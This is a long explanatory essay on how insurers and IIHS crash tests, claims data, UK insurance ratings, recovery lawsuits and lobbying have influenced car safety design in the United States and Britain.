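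The sample was only seven small SUVs, and not every difference between the two sides was deliberate. Pedals and steering parts brace the driver's footwell, so a car is never quite symmetrical. The differences in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. The Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, but on the passenger's side the dummy's head slid between two airbags. Still, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) found that intrusion was the main reason the passenger-side results were worse, and normal variation can't plausibly explain 13 inches of intrusion.

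The best evidence that carmakers were responding to incentives is a check run alongside the study. IIHS put the RAV4 and the CR-V through the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, where their drivers sit, so carmakers that sold a model worldwide had to make both sides strong. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had a reason to strengthen only the left side for it.

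IIHS has two main ways to deal with this. It can test whatever carmakers have neglected, as it did in 2017 with the passenger-side test, and it can tie its awards to the results. For 2018, its top award required a good or acceptable rating in that test. Of the first 13 midsize cars it tested, 10 rated good, 1 acceptable and 2 marginal. None had a marginal or poor structure, and the worst problem was that some passengers' heads slid off the airbags. These were midsize cars, not small SUVs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Some of the credit may belong to the government, because the improved airbags also seemed to suit a federal test then under consideration.

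A tester can also make its test less predictable. For the roof test, IIHS chose at random whether to press the driver's or passenger's side, so carmakers had to reinforce both. Mays, a journalist at Cars.com, reported that IIHS was considering the same approach for the small overlap test. A random choice costs almost nothing extra and could have kept carmakers from strengthening only the tested side from the start. But it would have slowed the first improvements, because carmakers would have had to fix both sides before they could count on a good rating.

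Carmakers reinforced the cabin to pass the small overlap test, and a stronger cabin should help in other crashes too, so designing to a test isn't always bad. This doesn't show how much such changes reduced deaths on real roads. Improvements on the tested side also didn't reliably extend to the seat next to it, so it would be risky to assume that a rating measures safety in general.

### Four labels or a finer score

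The labels also affect what carmakers do. Cars with head scores of 300 and 560 both get a good rating for that reading, while a car with 570 gets only acceptable. A carmaker therefore has a strong reason to bring a score of 570 down to 560, but almost no reason to go lower, because buyers looking at the rating wouldn't see the difference.

Liu and colleagues estimated what would happen if buyers saw a precise safety score for each car instead. They first built the score, using crash-test measurements and records of real deaths to estimate how likely a typical driver was to die in each vehicle.

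Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with good ratings. If they are, those cars will have fewer deaths partly because of who drives them, and the ratings will seem to matter more than they do. The economists used the cutoffs between labels to separate the effect of the driver from the effect of the car. Two cars just on either side of a cutoff should protect people almost equally well, but buyers see different labels. If deaths drop suddenly at the cutoff, the drivers are the likely cause. The economists estimated that drop and removed it from their score.

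They then used monthly American sales of new vehicles from 2013 to 2017 to estimate how buyers weighed crash ratings against features such as price and fuel economy. They used simulations to find which cars people would have bought if they had seen the precise scores. In the simulations, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States, and consumers were better off by about $7 billion over the five years.

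This result depends on carmakers building the same cars as before. Without the labels, a company just below a limit would lose the extra incentive to reach it and might spend less on safety, but a company already above the limit would gain a reason to keep improving. It isn't possible to tell from theory alone which effect would be larger. Liu and colleagues argue that carmakers would have to cut back on safety a great deal to cancel out the benefit, and conclude that finer scores would save lives.

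The assumption that buyers would pay as much attention to a precise score as to a simple label is harder to defend. The economists set this issue aside, although they cite research suggesting that simplified ratings can be more noticeable and other research suggesting that such ratings discourage people from looking at details. A Top Safety Pick badge is easier to put in an advertisement than a driver's estimated chance of dying. If many buyers ignored the new score, it could save far fewer than 1,850 lives a year.

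IIHS might be able to use both. The Energy Star programme for appliances, which Liu and colleagues mention, gives efficient products a badge and also publishes an estimate of each product's energy use.

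## How claims data feed into premiums, and how weak the price signal is

Even without publishing a rating, insurers can charge less to insure a safer car, which gives drivers a reason to choose it and carmakers a reason to build more like it. In the United States, though, the choice of model usually changes a premium only slightly, and there is little evidence that carmakers have redesigned cars in response. The claims records behind those premiums have probably been more useful for showing which safety features work.

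### From claims to a score

HLDI calculates each model's yearly losses from claim frequency and average payment, the same way as the $604 average for collision cover. It bases frequency on insured vehicle years, where a car covered for a full year counts as one and a car covered for six months counts as half. For injuries, its public tables for individual models give only claim frequency.

The results partly reflect who owns each car and where they drive it. According to IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model*, HLDI therefore adjusts for the driver's age, gender and marital status, the state, population density, and whether the insurer classes the driver as standard or high risk. For collision and comprehensive cover, it also adjusts for the deductible.

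HLDI then compares each model's losses with the average for all passenger vehicles, which it sets at 100. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, republishes the collision scores for car buyers. A score of 122 means losses are 22% worse than average, according to NHTSA's *Comparison of Differences in Insurance Costs for Passenger Cars, Station Wagons/Passenger Vans* (2023).

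The table gives an illustrative case for collision cover, in which Ana drives a hatchback model whose owners are younger than average and would file 10% more claims in any car. Only the $604 average is a real figure, and an actual adjustment would involve many factors at once.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency | 3,500 claims ÷ 50,000 insured vehicle years | 7 per 100 |
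| Average payment | $38.5 million ÷ 3,500 claims | $11,000 |
| Loss before adjustment | 0.07 × $11,000 | $770 a year |
| Loss after adjustment | $770 ÷ 1.1 | $700 a year |
| Relative score | $700 ÷ $604 × 100 | 116 |

Without the adjustment, the hatchback would have scored 127, and its design would have taken the blame for its owners' driving.

Say Ana pays $1,500 a year for her whole policy, including $600 for collision cover. If her insurer raised the collision part by the full 16%, she would pay $96 more. If it gave the score half that weight, she would pay $48 more, or about 3% of her total premium.

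### What claims show that crash tests can't

A crash test starts with a crash, so it can't show how often a car gets into one. HLDI addressed this question in one of its first findings, that smaller cars had higher collision losses than larger ones, according to IIHS. Most people had assumed the opposite, and many thought small cars were better at avoiding crashes because they were easier to manoeuvre.

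That pattern has since changed. Huang explains that among recent models of the same type, larger vehicles generally have higher collision losses because they cost more to buy and repair. Their occupants still file fewer injury claims, so a buyer who used collision losses as a guide to safety could pick a less safe car. NHTSA warns in its booklet that the scores do not indicate how safe a vehicle is for its occupants.

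Claims can also show whether a safety feature works on real roads. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Engineers can check on a test track that it straightens the car, but not how often ordinary drivers get into skids it can correct. HLDI found that vehicles with the system had 15 to 17% lower collision losses. At recent average losses, that would save insurers $91 to $103 per car per year. IIHS says that more carmakers began including the system after seeing this result and IIHS's own research. The federal government now requires it on all new passenger vehicles. The carmakers were responding to published findings, so this doesn't show that premiums influenced them.

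Claims data sometimes show that a change has achieved little. The first federal bumper standard, which IIHS credits to its own tests, required 1973 cars to protect certain safety equipment in very slow crashes. Many people hoped it would also reduce repair bills. HLDI's *Automobile Insurance Losses Collision Coverages* (1973) compared 20 of the new models with their 1972 versions, using data from the same insurers and period. The average loss per insured vehicle year was $49 for the 1973 models and $50 for the 1972 ones. The results covered only the first ten months, but they gave insurers little reason to expect large savings.

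Theft claims revealed a design problem that no crash test would have found. From mid-2020, theft losses rose sharply for Hyundai and Kia models without electronic immobilisers, which stop a thief from starting the engine without the right key. The losses began to fall after an anti-theft software upgrade in February 2023.

Claims data have their own problems. In NHTSA's 2023 booklet, the Dodge Charger has a collision score of 209, the version with a HEMI engine scores 316, and the SRT Hellcat scores 449. These are versions of the same car, so differences in power, price and drivers probably affect the scores more than differences in crash protection. Huang notes that the Charger's two-door relative, the Challenger, seems to attract aggressive drivers. HLDI can adjust for a driver's age, but not easily for how much they like to drive fast.

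A low claim frequency can also make a car look safer when its owner just rarely drives it, because HLDI's list of adjustments doesn't include mileage. Households with luxury or sports cars often have more vehicles than drivers, so some of those cars stay parked on many days.

### Where the price signal fades

In *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, Logue (2015) compares premiums to a tax on risk. Insurers charge more for vehicles that are more likely to crash, more likely to harm others, or more expensive to repair. This gives buyers a reason to consider those risks, though Logue claims only that it matters "at the margins".

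Many insurers use HLDI's data to adjust the collision part of the premium, but usually not by much. NHTSA says in its booklet that a model's collision record is unlikely to change the total premium by more than 10%, which would be $150 a year for Ana. Drivers who don't buy collision cover, or whose insurers don't use the data, see no difference.

The 10% figure may be out of date. NHTSA's *Comparison of Differences in Insurance Costs for Passenger Cars, Station Wagons* (2014) has the same estimate in the same words, and neither edition shows how it was calculated. Insurers may now price individual models more precisely. Still, the differences in losses are much larger than 10%. Among small cars in the 2023 booklet, the Subaru Crosstrek scores 57 and the Hyundai Elantra 170. At the recent average of $604, that gap is about $680 a year in collision losses alone.

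Some of that difference may reach premiums through other factors, because insurers also consider the car's value and the driver's age, record, mileage and address. But a buyer who gets a high quote can't easily tell how much of it is due to the car. A carmaker has even less reason to respond to a price that depends so much on who is driving and where.

Repair costs weaken the safety signal further. Owners of small sports cars file about half as many collision claims as the average owner, but each claim costs more than two and a half times as much, so these cars cost insurers 32% more than average for collision cover, according to HLDI. Safety equipment can have a similar effect, because crash-avoidance sensors are expensive to replace when a car does crash. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that nearly all the features and combinations it studied were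 associated with lower losses for damage to other people's property, but a few were associated with slightly higher collision losses.

A single premium can also fail to reflect the danger a vehicle poses to other people. Very large pickups have collision losses 12% below average, which saves insurers about $72 a year. But their losses for injuries to people outside the vehicle are 33% above average, which costs insurers about $64 a year, according to HLDI. Because these differences nearly cancel out, an insurer that charged exactly what the two types of cover cost would charge about the same for a very large pickup as for an average vehicle.

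State rules can also limit the price signal. In 1988, California voters passed Proposition 103, which requires insurers to give the most weight to a driver's record, annual mileage and years of experience, in that order. Insurers can use other factors only with approval and must give them less weight (Jaffee and Russell, 1998, *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry*). The model of car is one of those other factors.

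Jaffee and Russell also cite a study of Massachusetts from about 1990, where expected costs varied by a factor of 4.4 between groups of drivers but premiums varied only by a factor of 3. The study shows how regulation can keep premiums from matching risk, though it concerned drivers rather than cars, and the rules may have changed since. Voters had understandable reasons for wanting such regulation, because people living on opposite sides of a street in California could face premiums that differed by a factor of two.

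Even without such rules, an insurer might gain little from developing a better way to price cars. Jaffee and Russell point out that competitors could see the new prices and copy them without paying for the research. Shared data from HLDI partly solves this problem, but it gives insurers similar information, so none gains much advantage by using it.

Buyers may not see the information at all. Dealers once had to give them NHTSA's booklet comparing insurance costs, but Congress repealed that requirement in January 2013. Buyers can still find the booklet online or ask for quotes before choosing a car, but they have to think to do so.

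The information also arrives late because HLDI needs time to collect enough claims on a new model. The record of an older car with the same name may not apply after a major redesign. A carmaker that has just made a car safer therefore can't point to lower losses during the car's first months on sale, but a crash-test rating can be ready much sooner.

The price signal that reaches the carmaker may be too weak to justify a better design. In another illustrative case, a $200 part cuts a car's collision losses by 10%, or about $60 a year, which saves insurers $720 over twelve years. But if insurers pass on only half the savings and the first owner sells the car after five years, that owner saves $150. The part isn't worth $200 to the first owner unless it also raises the resale price or the owner values the extra safety.

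Baker and Swedloff wrote in 2013 that they could not find "much econometric research" on the effects of risk-based car premiums. The studies they cite are mainly about drivers. One found that accidents fell when premiums began to depend on drivers' records, and another found that accidents rose when regulators held premiums down. There is also some evidence that families consider insurance costs when choosing a teenager's car. None of this evidence shows that a carmaker changed a design to make a car cheaper to insure.

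Baker and Swedloff still expected premiums to have a significant effect, because insurance is a noticeable cost of owning a car. They thought discounts for safety features would work especially well, since buyers also value the safety itself. That is plausible, but it makes the discount's effect harder to identify, because a driver who already wants better brakes might have bought them without the discount.

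### How British insurers rate cars

British insurers have a more direct way to rate a car. In 1969 they formed a research centre, now known as Thatcham Research, to reduce the cost of claims while maintaining safety standards. Thatcham assesses new models for a panel that has traditionally put each one into an insurance group from 1 to 50. Insurers combine the group with details about the driver to set a premium, as Age UK's *What insurance group is my car?* explains. Because Thatcham examines the car itself, insurers can rate a new model without waiting years for claims.

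The groups have rewarded at least one important safety feature, automatic emergency braking, which stops or slows a car when its driver fails to react to traffic ahead. In 2012, the Volvo V40 went into a group two to three levels lower because every V40 had the system, according to Honest John's *Volvo safety systems lower insurance groups* (2012). The Volkswagen Golf later received a rating up to five groups below an equivalent car for the same reason, according to Thatcham Research's *Golf Drives Down Personal Injury*.

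Claims data suggest that the lower ratings were reasonable. *AEB Real World Validation Using UK Motor Insurance Claims Data*, by Doyle, Edwards and Avery, used records from 12 insurers with nearly 60% of the British market. It compared the Volvo XC60, which had automatic braking as standard, with similar SUVs that didn't have it. The XC60 had 21% fewer claims for injuries to other people (95% confidence interval 8 to 32%). Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower, and claims for damage to the XC60 itself were 6% lower.

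The researchers had no data on the drivers' ages, how far they drove, or whether they drove in cities. Volvo buyers might be unusually careful, so the researchers also checked the larger Volvo XC90, which had more claims than the XC60. That makes careful Volvo drivers a less likely explanation, but people who buy different Volvos may drive differently.

The Golf showed a larger difference, with 45% fewer injury claims than a group of small family cars. Thatcham had expected a smaller difference based on its own tests, so something other than automatic braking may explain part of it. The closest comparison is with the basic version of the same Golf, which lacked automatic braking. Doyle and colleagues' figures imply that the basic version had about twice as many injury claims, but the sample was small, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8.

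It is less clear that the ratings led carmakers to install automatic braking. Volvo had already made the system standard on the XC60 in 2008, four years before the V40 got its lower rating. Volkswagen UK's director said the Golf's adaptive cruise control had led to lower insurance groups, according to Wheels24's *Autobraking See just how good they are* (2015). Volkswagen had evidently noticed the benefit, but that doesn't show it chose the equipment for that reason.

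In September 2024, Thatcham introduced the Vehicle Risk Rating, which is replacing the groups for new models. What Car?'s *Rating every vehicle for safety, security and sustainable repair* explains that each car gets five separate scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 99. The damage score reflects how much damage a car takes in a collision, and the repair score covers parts, repair methods and labour. The safety score covers crash protection and systems such as automatic braking. The other two cover security against theft and how the car's performance affects the chance of a crash.

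The separate scores help when a feature makes a car safer but more expensive to repair. For example, replacing a windscreen used to cost about £400 but can now cost £1,500 or more, partly because a garage has to recalibrate the sensors behind it. With one combined score, the higher repair cost could hide the safety benefit. Thatcham can also update the new scores as parts become cheaper or claims reveal a problem. Under the old system, a car's group stayed the same after launch.

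But buyers learn less from the new system than they did from the old one. According to Tooze's *What are vehicle risk ratings?*, drivers still couldn't look up their car's scores in February 2026 and could see the effect only in an insurance quote. Carmakers, however, can discuss the results with Thatcham and learn what to change.

The Chinese brand Jaecoo is the clearest example of a carmaker responding. Its British director, Victor Zhang, said that after feedback from Thatcham, the company reinforced the rear crash structure, added a better alarm and built a £3 million parts centre in Coventry. Its cars then moved from insurance groups in the low 30s to the low 20s, according to Autocar's *Thatcham Research's VRR is set to reshape UK insurance*. This is the company's own account, given at an event alongside Thatcham, but the changes are specific and fit what the ratings measure.

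Zhang said the better ratings had helped the company win over leasing companies and fleet buyers, who closely watch running costs. A fleet manager buying 500 cars has much more reason to notice a £100 difference in premiums than a family buying one. Businesses that buy AI systems might also closely watch the price of insuring them.

Jaecoo's changes also show that an insurance rating can encourage improvements other than safety. The stronger rear structure might protect passengers, or it might mainly reduce repair bills. The alarm makes the car harder to steal, and the parts centre makes it quicker and cheaper to fix, but neither would prevent an injury in a crash.

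## Recovering claims from manufacturers and pressing for legal standards

Premiums affect carmakers only through their customers, but lawsuits and federal rules affect them directly. Insurers have sued carmakers mostly to try to recover money after the harm was done, while the rules they campaigned for have changed what carmakers build.

### One brake failure, from claim to court

In a recovery action, an insurer takes over the legal rights of the customer it has paid. Suppose Ana hit Ben's car because her brakes failed, not because she was looking at her phone. Ben claims on his own collision cover, and his insurer pays the average $10,267. The insurer can then sue the maker of Ana's car for that amount, and usually for Ben's $500 deductible too. Insurers could bring the same kind of claim after a driverless car crashes or an AI model causes a loss.

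The insurer's case is no stronger than Ben's would have been. The insurer generally has to prove that the brakes were defective when the car left the manufacturer, that the defect caused the crash, and that the crash caused the damage. The carmaker might reply that Ana missed scheduled services or that a garage fitted the wrong part. An engineer usually has to examine the brakes to settle this, but Ana's insurer may already have sold the wreck for scrap.

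It can be even harder to recover the cost of the defective car itself. In many states, under the economic loss rule, a buyer whose product damages only itself can't sue for negligence and has to rely on the warranty or other contract rights. If Ana's insurer pays for her car, the warranty may have run out years before the brakes failed.

Even a good case may not be worth bringing. If the engineer and lawyers cost $30,000 and Ben's insurer has a 60% chance of winning $10,767, it can expect to recover about $6,460 and so lose about $23,500 on average by suing. A carmaker that knows this has little reason to settle.

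Pooling claims can make a suit worthwhile because one investigation can serve every crash with the same cause. Suppose a joint investigation costs $500,000, since the carmaker will fight harder when more is at stake, and documenting each claim costs another $2,000. At the same odds, each claim contributes about $4,460 toward the shared cost after documentation, so the suit is worth bringing with at least 113 claims. With 200 claims, the insurers can expect to gain about $392,000, but they have a 40% chance of losing the $900,000 they spent. They also need to show that all 200 cars had the same defect.

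### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Several hundred insurers pooled their claims over Hyundai and Kia models without immobilisers, seeking more than $1 billion for thefts and damage, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The suits cover 14.3 million cars made from 2011 to 2022. Thieves learned to start them with a screwdriver and a USB cable after the method spread on social media in 2020. The insurers' joint complaint had 805 pages and 4,079 paragraphs, according to a filing in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. An insurer that covered only a few of the stolen cars could hardly have justified that much work alone.

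The insurers made consumer protection, warranty and fraud claims (Alaniz, 2023, *$1B Lawsuit Against Hyundai And Kia Isn't Going Away*). Such claims can sometimes succeed even when the main loss is the product itself. The carmakers replied that insurers had collected premiums for the risk of theft and shouldn't also recover the losses. Judge James Selna rejected that argument in November 2023. If he had accepted it, a carmaker could have saved money by leaving out a part while insurers, and eventually drivers, paid for the thefts.

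Selna also found enough support for the insurers' argument that the thefts were foreseeable, which mattered because thieves, not carmakers, had taken the cars. His ruling let the case continue but didn't decide who was right.

State Automobile Mutual's test case against Hyundai's American subsidiary was due for trial in May 2026, according to *Insurer Rips Hyundai's Early Exit Bid In Theft Bellwether Trial* (Chiem, 2026). The calendar of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) lists 13 May as the second day of a jury trial in the theft litigation. The outcome of that trial is unclear.

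The insurers also want to sue the Korean parent companies, which the district court dismissed from the case in 2024 after finding it had no jurisdiction over them. The insurers' lawyer argued that the parents had decided to create a version of these cars only for the American market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Demand Inclusion of Kia, Hyundai Parents in Theft Suits* (2025).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 14 September 2026 (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). The parents had argued that their American subsidiaries took ownership of the cars in Korea and handled everything afterwards. But shipping records listed the parents as the shippers, and more than 70% of each company's US-bound shipments went through California ports. The appeals court sent one part of the jurisdiction question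 back to the district court, so three and a half years after the first suits, the insurers still didn't know for certain whether they could sue the companies that designed the cars.

The insurers' suits probably didn't cause the main design changes. Hyundai had made immobilisers standard on its new American cars by November 2021. Hyundai and Kia began offering the anti-theft software upgrade in February 2023, before State Automobile Mutual filed its suit on 10 March. The software didn't always prevent theft. One man's car was stolen nine times, seven of them after the upgrade, according to Fortune (2025).

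State attorneys general obtained a stronger fix in December 2025. Hyundai and Kia agreed to fit a zinc sleeve that stops thieves from breaking open the ignition, and to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States. The carmakers estimated that the repairs could cost more than $500 million (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). Owners had won a separate $145 million settlement, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in January 2026 (Clough, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, 2026). The insurers' billion-dollar claim may have made the companies more willing to settle with the states, but there is no direct evidence of this.

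Starting in 2023, State Farm and other insurers also cut back on insuring the affected models, according to Actuarial Review. This may have discouraged people from buying them, but it also hurt existing owners, who had no say in the design.

Canada had required immobilisers in new cars since 2007, and Hyundai and Kia fitted them as standard on the same models there. American insurers could sue carmakers over defects throughout those years, but that was not enough to get immobilisers into American cars. A billion dollars across 14.3 million cars is about $70 per car. A carmaker would have given this amount much less weight when designing the car if it expected to pay a decade later, if at all.

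### Engine fires and Firestone tyres

Insurers did worse in an earlier dispute with the same two carmakers, Hyundai and Kia. They sued to recover what they had paid to roughly 7,000 customers whose engines had allegedly caught fire because of a defect. The carmakers argued that the suit came six years too late, and a federal judge dismissed the class claims in January 2024, according to Law360's *State Automobile Mutual Insurance Company et al v. Hyundai Motor America*.

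The insurers' suit came too late to be a plausible cause of Hyundai and Kia's engine recalls, because others had already forced the carmakers to act. The companies had been recalling cars since 2015, and a Hyundai engineer had reported safety problems to regulators in 2016. In 2020 the companies agreed to penalties of up to $210 million over how they had handled engine recalls.

In the Firestone tyre case, an insurer helped by reporting a pattern in its claims to the regulator. Sam Boyden, a researcher at State Farm, noticed claims in which the tread had peeled off Firestone tyres, often on Ford Explorers. In July 1998 he told NHTSA about 21 such cases. NHTSA didn't open an investigation, and Boyden reported more cases over the following year or so.

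A Houston television station broadcast a report on the tyres in February 2000, and many more complaints followed. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and in August Firestone recalled the 6.5 million affected tyres it believed were still in use. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Later in 2000, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give NHTSA early warning of possible defects, including information about injury claims.

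State Farm could see the pattern because it insured so many cars in so many states. But Boyden's warning had little effect until journalists publicised the problem. State Farm could use claims data to identify the danger nearly two years before the regulator investigated it, but could not order a recall.

Lawsuits can make this kind of warning less likely. Some lawyers for injured people had known about the tyre failures since 1996 but did not tell NHTSA, because they feared an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases. An insurer preparing a recovery action could have the same reason to withhold what it knows.

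### State Farm and the airbag rule

Insurers won their most important court victory against the government. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant and could be either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The rule would have applied to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by the 1984 model year.

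When the department wrote the rule, it expected carmakers to put airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, most of which would have been easy to detach and leave off. NHTSA, by then under the Reagan administration, concluded that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it. State Farm and an insurance trade association sued. The carmakers' trade association took NHTSA's side, which is why the case is called *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*.

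The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers in June 1983. All the justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. If carmakers intended to satisfy the rule with detachable belts, disallowing those belts was an obvious alternative to scrapping the whole rule.

The justices split five to four on whether NHTSA had also dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. The majority reasoned that laziness might increase the use of these belts, because they stay on unless somebody detaches them, whereas an ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip. Nader (2023), in *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety*, calls the decision unanimous, but only the part about airbags was.

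The ruling sent the issue back to the Transportation Department, which issued a new rule in 1984. That rule phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year. It would have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population had passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989, but too few states did. In 1991 Congress went further and required front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

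State Farm thus helped rescue a policy that the government was about to abandon. It could do this because a rule already existed and NHTSA had explained its withdrawal badly. The case would have been much less useful to an insurer demanding a new rule or fighting a carefully justified withdrawal.

Insurers had also spent years arguing for airbags outside court. According to Nader, Allstate's chief executive, Archie Boe, championed them in the late 1970s. IIHS showed a congressional committee highlights of crash tests in which airbags worked. Its tests led to other federal action. For instance, the government required rollover warnings on some vehicles after IIHS demonstrated that the Jeep CJ tended to roll over.

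### Paying for a lobby

About a dozen property insurers also fund a separate organisation, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, to press for safety laws. Consumer leaders sit on its board alongside insurance company representatives. Nader traces its origin to the 1988 California vote on Proposition 103, which insurers lost. He says some executives agreed to start the group to look better to their customers, so saving money on claims was evidently not the only motive.

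Advocates has an annual budget of only $2.5 million. Nader credits it with helping to pass federal mandates for electronic stability control and side airbags. He also describes a 2020 report by the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, which found that Advocates had contributed to 444 state laws and helped block the repeal of at least 66. The report estimated that this work had saved insurers $773 billion since 1990.

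Advocates can't reasonably take credit for that whole figure, because many other people worked for the same laws, and some of those laws would probably have passed anyway. Nader is also an enthusiastic supporter of the group. But the group's budget is so small that the case for funding it doesn't depend on the full figure. If Advocates were responsible for only 0.1% of those savings, it would have saved insurers $773 million, about ten times thirty years of its current budget.

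Even so, Nader complained that Geico and Progressive hadn't contributed. Unlike IIHS, Advocates has no private loss data to withhold from insurers that don't pay, which may help explain why it has so few funders.

### The promise on automatic braking

Insurers have also helped change designs without a law. In 2015 IIHS and NHTSA announced that 10 carmakers had agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard. By March 2016 the group had grown to 20, with more than 99% of the American market, and had set deadlines of September 2022 for most cars and light trucks and September 2025 for heavier pickups and vans.

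IIHS expected the agreement to make the technology standard three years sooner than a federal rule could, and to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in that time. By the end of 2023, all 20 companies had fitted it to at least 95% of their new light vehicles, though some had missed the original date.

The agreement was quick partly because its requirements were modest. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two IIHS tests, which began at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. It didn't have to detect pedestrians. Carmakers faced no fine for breaking their promise, but the IIHS ratings, which had covered these systems since 2013, gave them a reason to keep it.

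Some safety campaigners objected from the start. In January 2016 a group that included Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, petitioned the agency for a binding rule. The agency declined, but it issued a binding rule in 2024. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians in the dark. The original deadline was September 2029. The carmakers' main trade association sued to overturn the rule in January 2025.

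The voluntary agreement therefore put basic automatic braking in nearly all new cars years before a demanding rule could take effect. It may also have delayed that rule by making it seem less urgent. Carmakers were already adding automatic braking before they signed, so some cars would have had it anyway.

### Should the law make insurers regulate?

All of these efforts targeted carmakers. Logue considers how tort law, which lets people sue over negligence and other civil wrongs, affects how insurers supervise their own policyholders. Insurers already collect information about risk when they sell policies and pay claims, but they seldom inspect what policyholders do and demand specific changes.

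Logue suggests that fear of being sued may be one reason. Suppose an insurer inspecting a haulage company's lorries carelessly misses a worn brake, and one of the lorries hits Ben. In most states, Ben may be able to sue the insurer for negligent inspection. If the insurer had never inspected the lorries, it would generally owe him nothing.

Some states have passed laws to protect insurers from such suits, which should encourage inspections. But an insurer that can't be sued has less reason to inspect carefully, because it pays for harm only up to the policy limit. If the haulage company has $1 million of cover and the crash does $5 million of harm, the insurer pays only a fifth. Logue also considers the opposite approach, in which courts would hold insurers responsible for failing to recommend reasonable safety measures, so they could no longer avoid liability by doing nothing.

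One objection to this liability is that insurers would pass on its cost or stop covering risky businesses, which might leave some policyholders with neither insurance nor inspections. Insurers may also leave policyholders alone because safety visits don't save enough in claims. Ana's expected claims are about $960 a year, so a $100 annual visit would have to prevent more than a tenth of them to pay for itself. A duty limited to reasonable measures might not require that visit, but then it wouldn't change much for ordinary drivers.

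Such a duty would do even less to change car design, unless it also applied to the carmaker's own liability insurer.

### Lawsuits or lobbying

Recovery actions have some advantages over lobbying. An insurer that wins one keeps the money, so it doesn't have to persuade its rivals to share the cost of a public benefit. It can also sue when the government has no interest in new rules. A carmaker that expects to pay for the losses its defects cause has a reason to prevent those defects, even if no regulator has thought of the problem.

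But a recovery action usually requires a defect, and many of the largest safety improvements were features that carmakers could legally leave out. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 Honda was defective because it had no driver's airbag. The Court held that the suit would conflict with a 1984 federal rule that deliberately let carmakers phase in different kinds of restraint. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring carmakers to install airbags.

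Lobbying has therefore influenced car design more than lawsuits have, though often slowly. The government first proposed passive restraints in 1969, nearly thirty years before every new car had to have front airbags. Insurers can both lobby and sue, and successful lawsuits might make carmakers less opposed to a rule. But insurers can't sue until they have losses to recover, and some of the Hyundai and Kia models had been on the road for nearly a decade before large numbers of thieves learned how to start them.

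## How much safety the insurers added

Insurers helped bring about new rules and better cars, but the case for copying them depends on how much harm they prevented. In June 2026, IIHS published an estimate that its crash tests alone saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. Independent research also finds that the tests saved lives, but the number is much less certain, mainly because nobody knows how far carmakers would have improved their cars without the tests.

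### How IIHS counted the lives

Schumacher and colleagues covered five tests: the original moderate overlap, side and roof tests, and the small overlap tests on the driver's and passenger's sides. For each test, they used a federal census of fatal crashes to count deaths in the matching kind of crash. The frontal tests' counts included people in the front seats who died after a frontal impact. The side test's count included people in the seats next to the doors, and the roof test's count included people who died in rollovers.

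They divided these deaths by the number of registered vehicles, then compared the rate for vehicles rated good with the rate for all the other vehicles IIHS had rated. If good vehicles had 30 deaths per million and the others had 50, a good rating would count as 40% effective.

They then estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good vehicles on the road had never risen. The lives saved in a given year are

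deaths × effectiveness × (current share − starting share) ÷ (1 − effectiveness × current share).

Suppose 1,000 people die in side crashes in a year when 80% of vehicles are rated good, up from 10% at the start, and a good rating halves the risk of death. With no good vehicles, there would have been 1,000 ÷ 0.6, or 1,667 deaths. With 10% good vehicles, there would have been 5% fewer, or 1,583. The test therefore gets credit for saving 583 lives that year.

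The starting share for the side and roof tests is from the year IIHS introduced each test. The starting share for the moderate overlap test is from 1999, four years after that test began, because carmakers needed time to respond to the first ratings.

| Test | Effectiveness with a seat belt | Effectiveness without one | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 19% | 44% | 24,920 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 20% | 25% | 3,592 |
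| Small overlap, passenger's side | 3% | 16% | 185 |
| Side | 47% | 58% | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% | 1,432 |

The three frontal tests account for 28,697 of the lives saved. The moderate overlap and side tests together account for about nine tenths of the total, partly because they have had the most time to affect the cars on the road.

Other safety equipment was spreading during the same years, and not all of it was due to the tests. Schumacher and colleagues therefore included only vehicles with standard front airbags. From the 2008 model year on, they also required standard side airbags and electronic stability control, because the government had issued final rules on both in 2007. For older models, the results still include some of the benefit of side airbags, which the side test was meant to encourage.

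The start date of the equipment requirement made only a modest difference to the estimate, which ranged from 50,349 to 55,149 lives before any adjustment for seat belts. The researchers chose the 2008 version, which gave 52,937, because it was in the middle. Calculating the results separately for people with and without belts reduced the total to 48,352.

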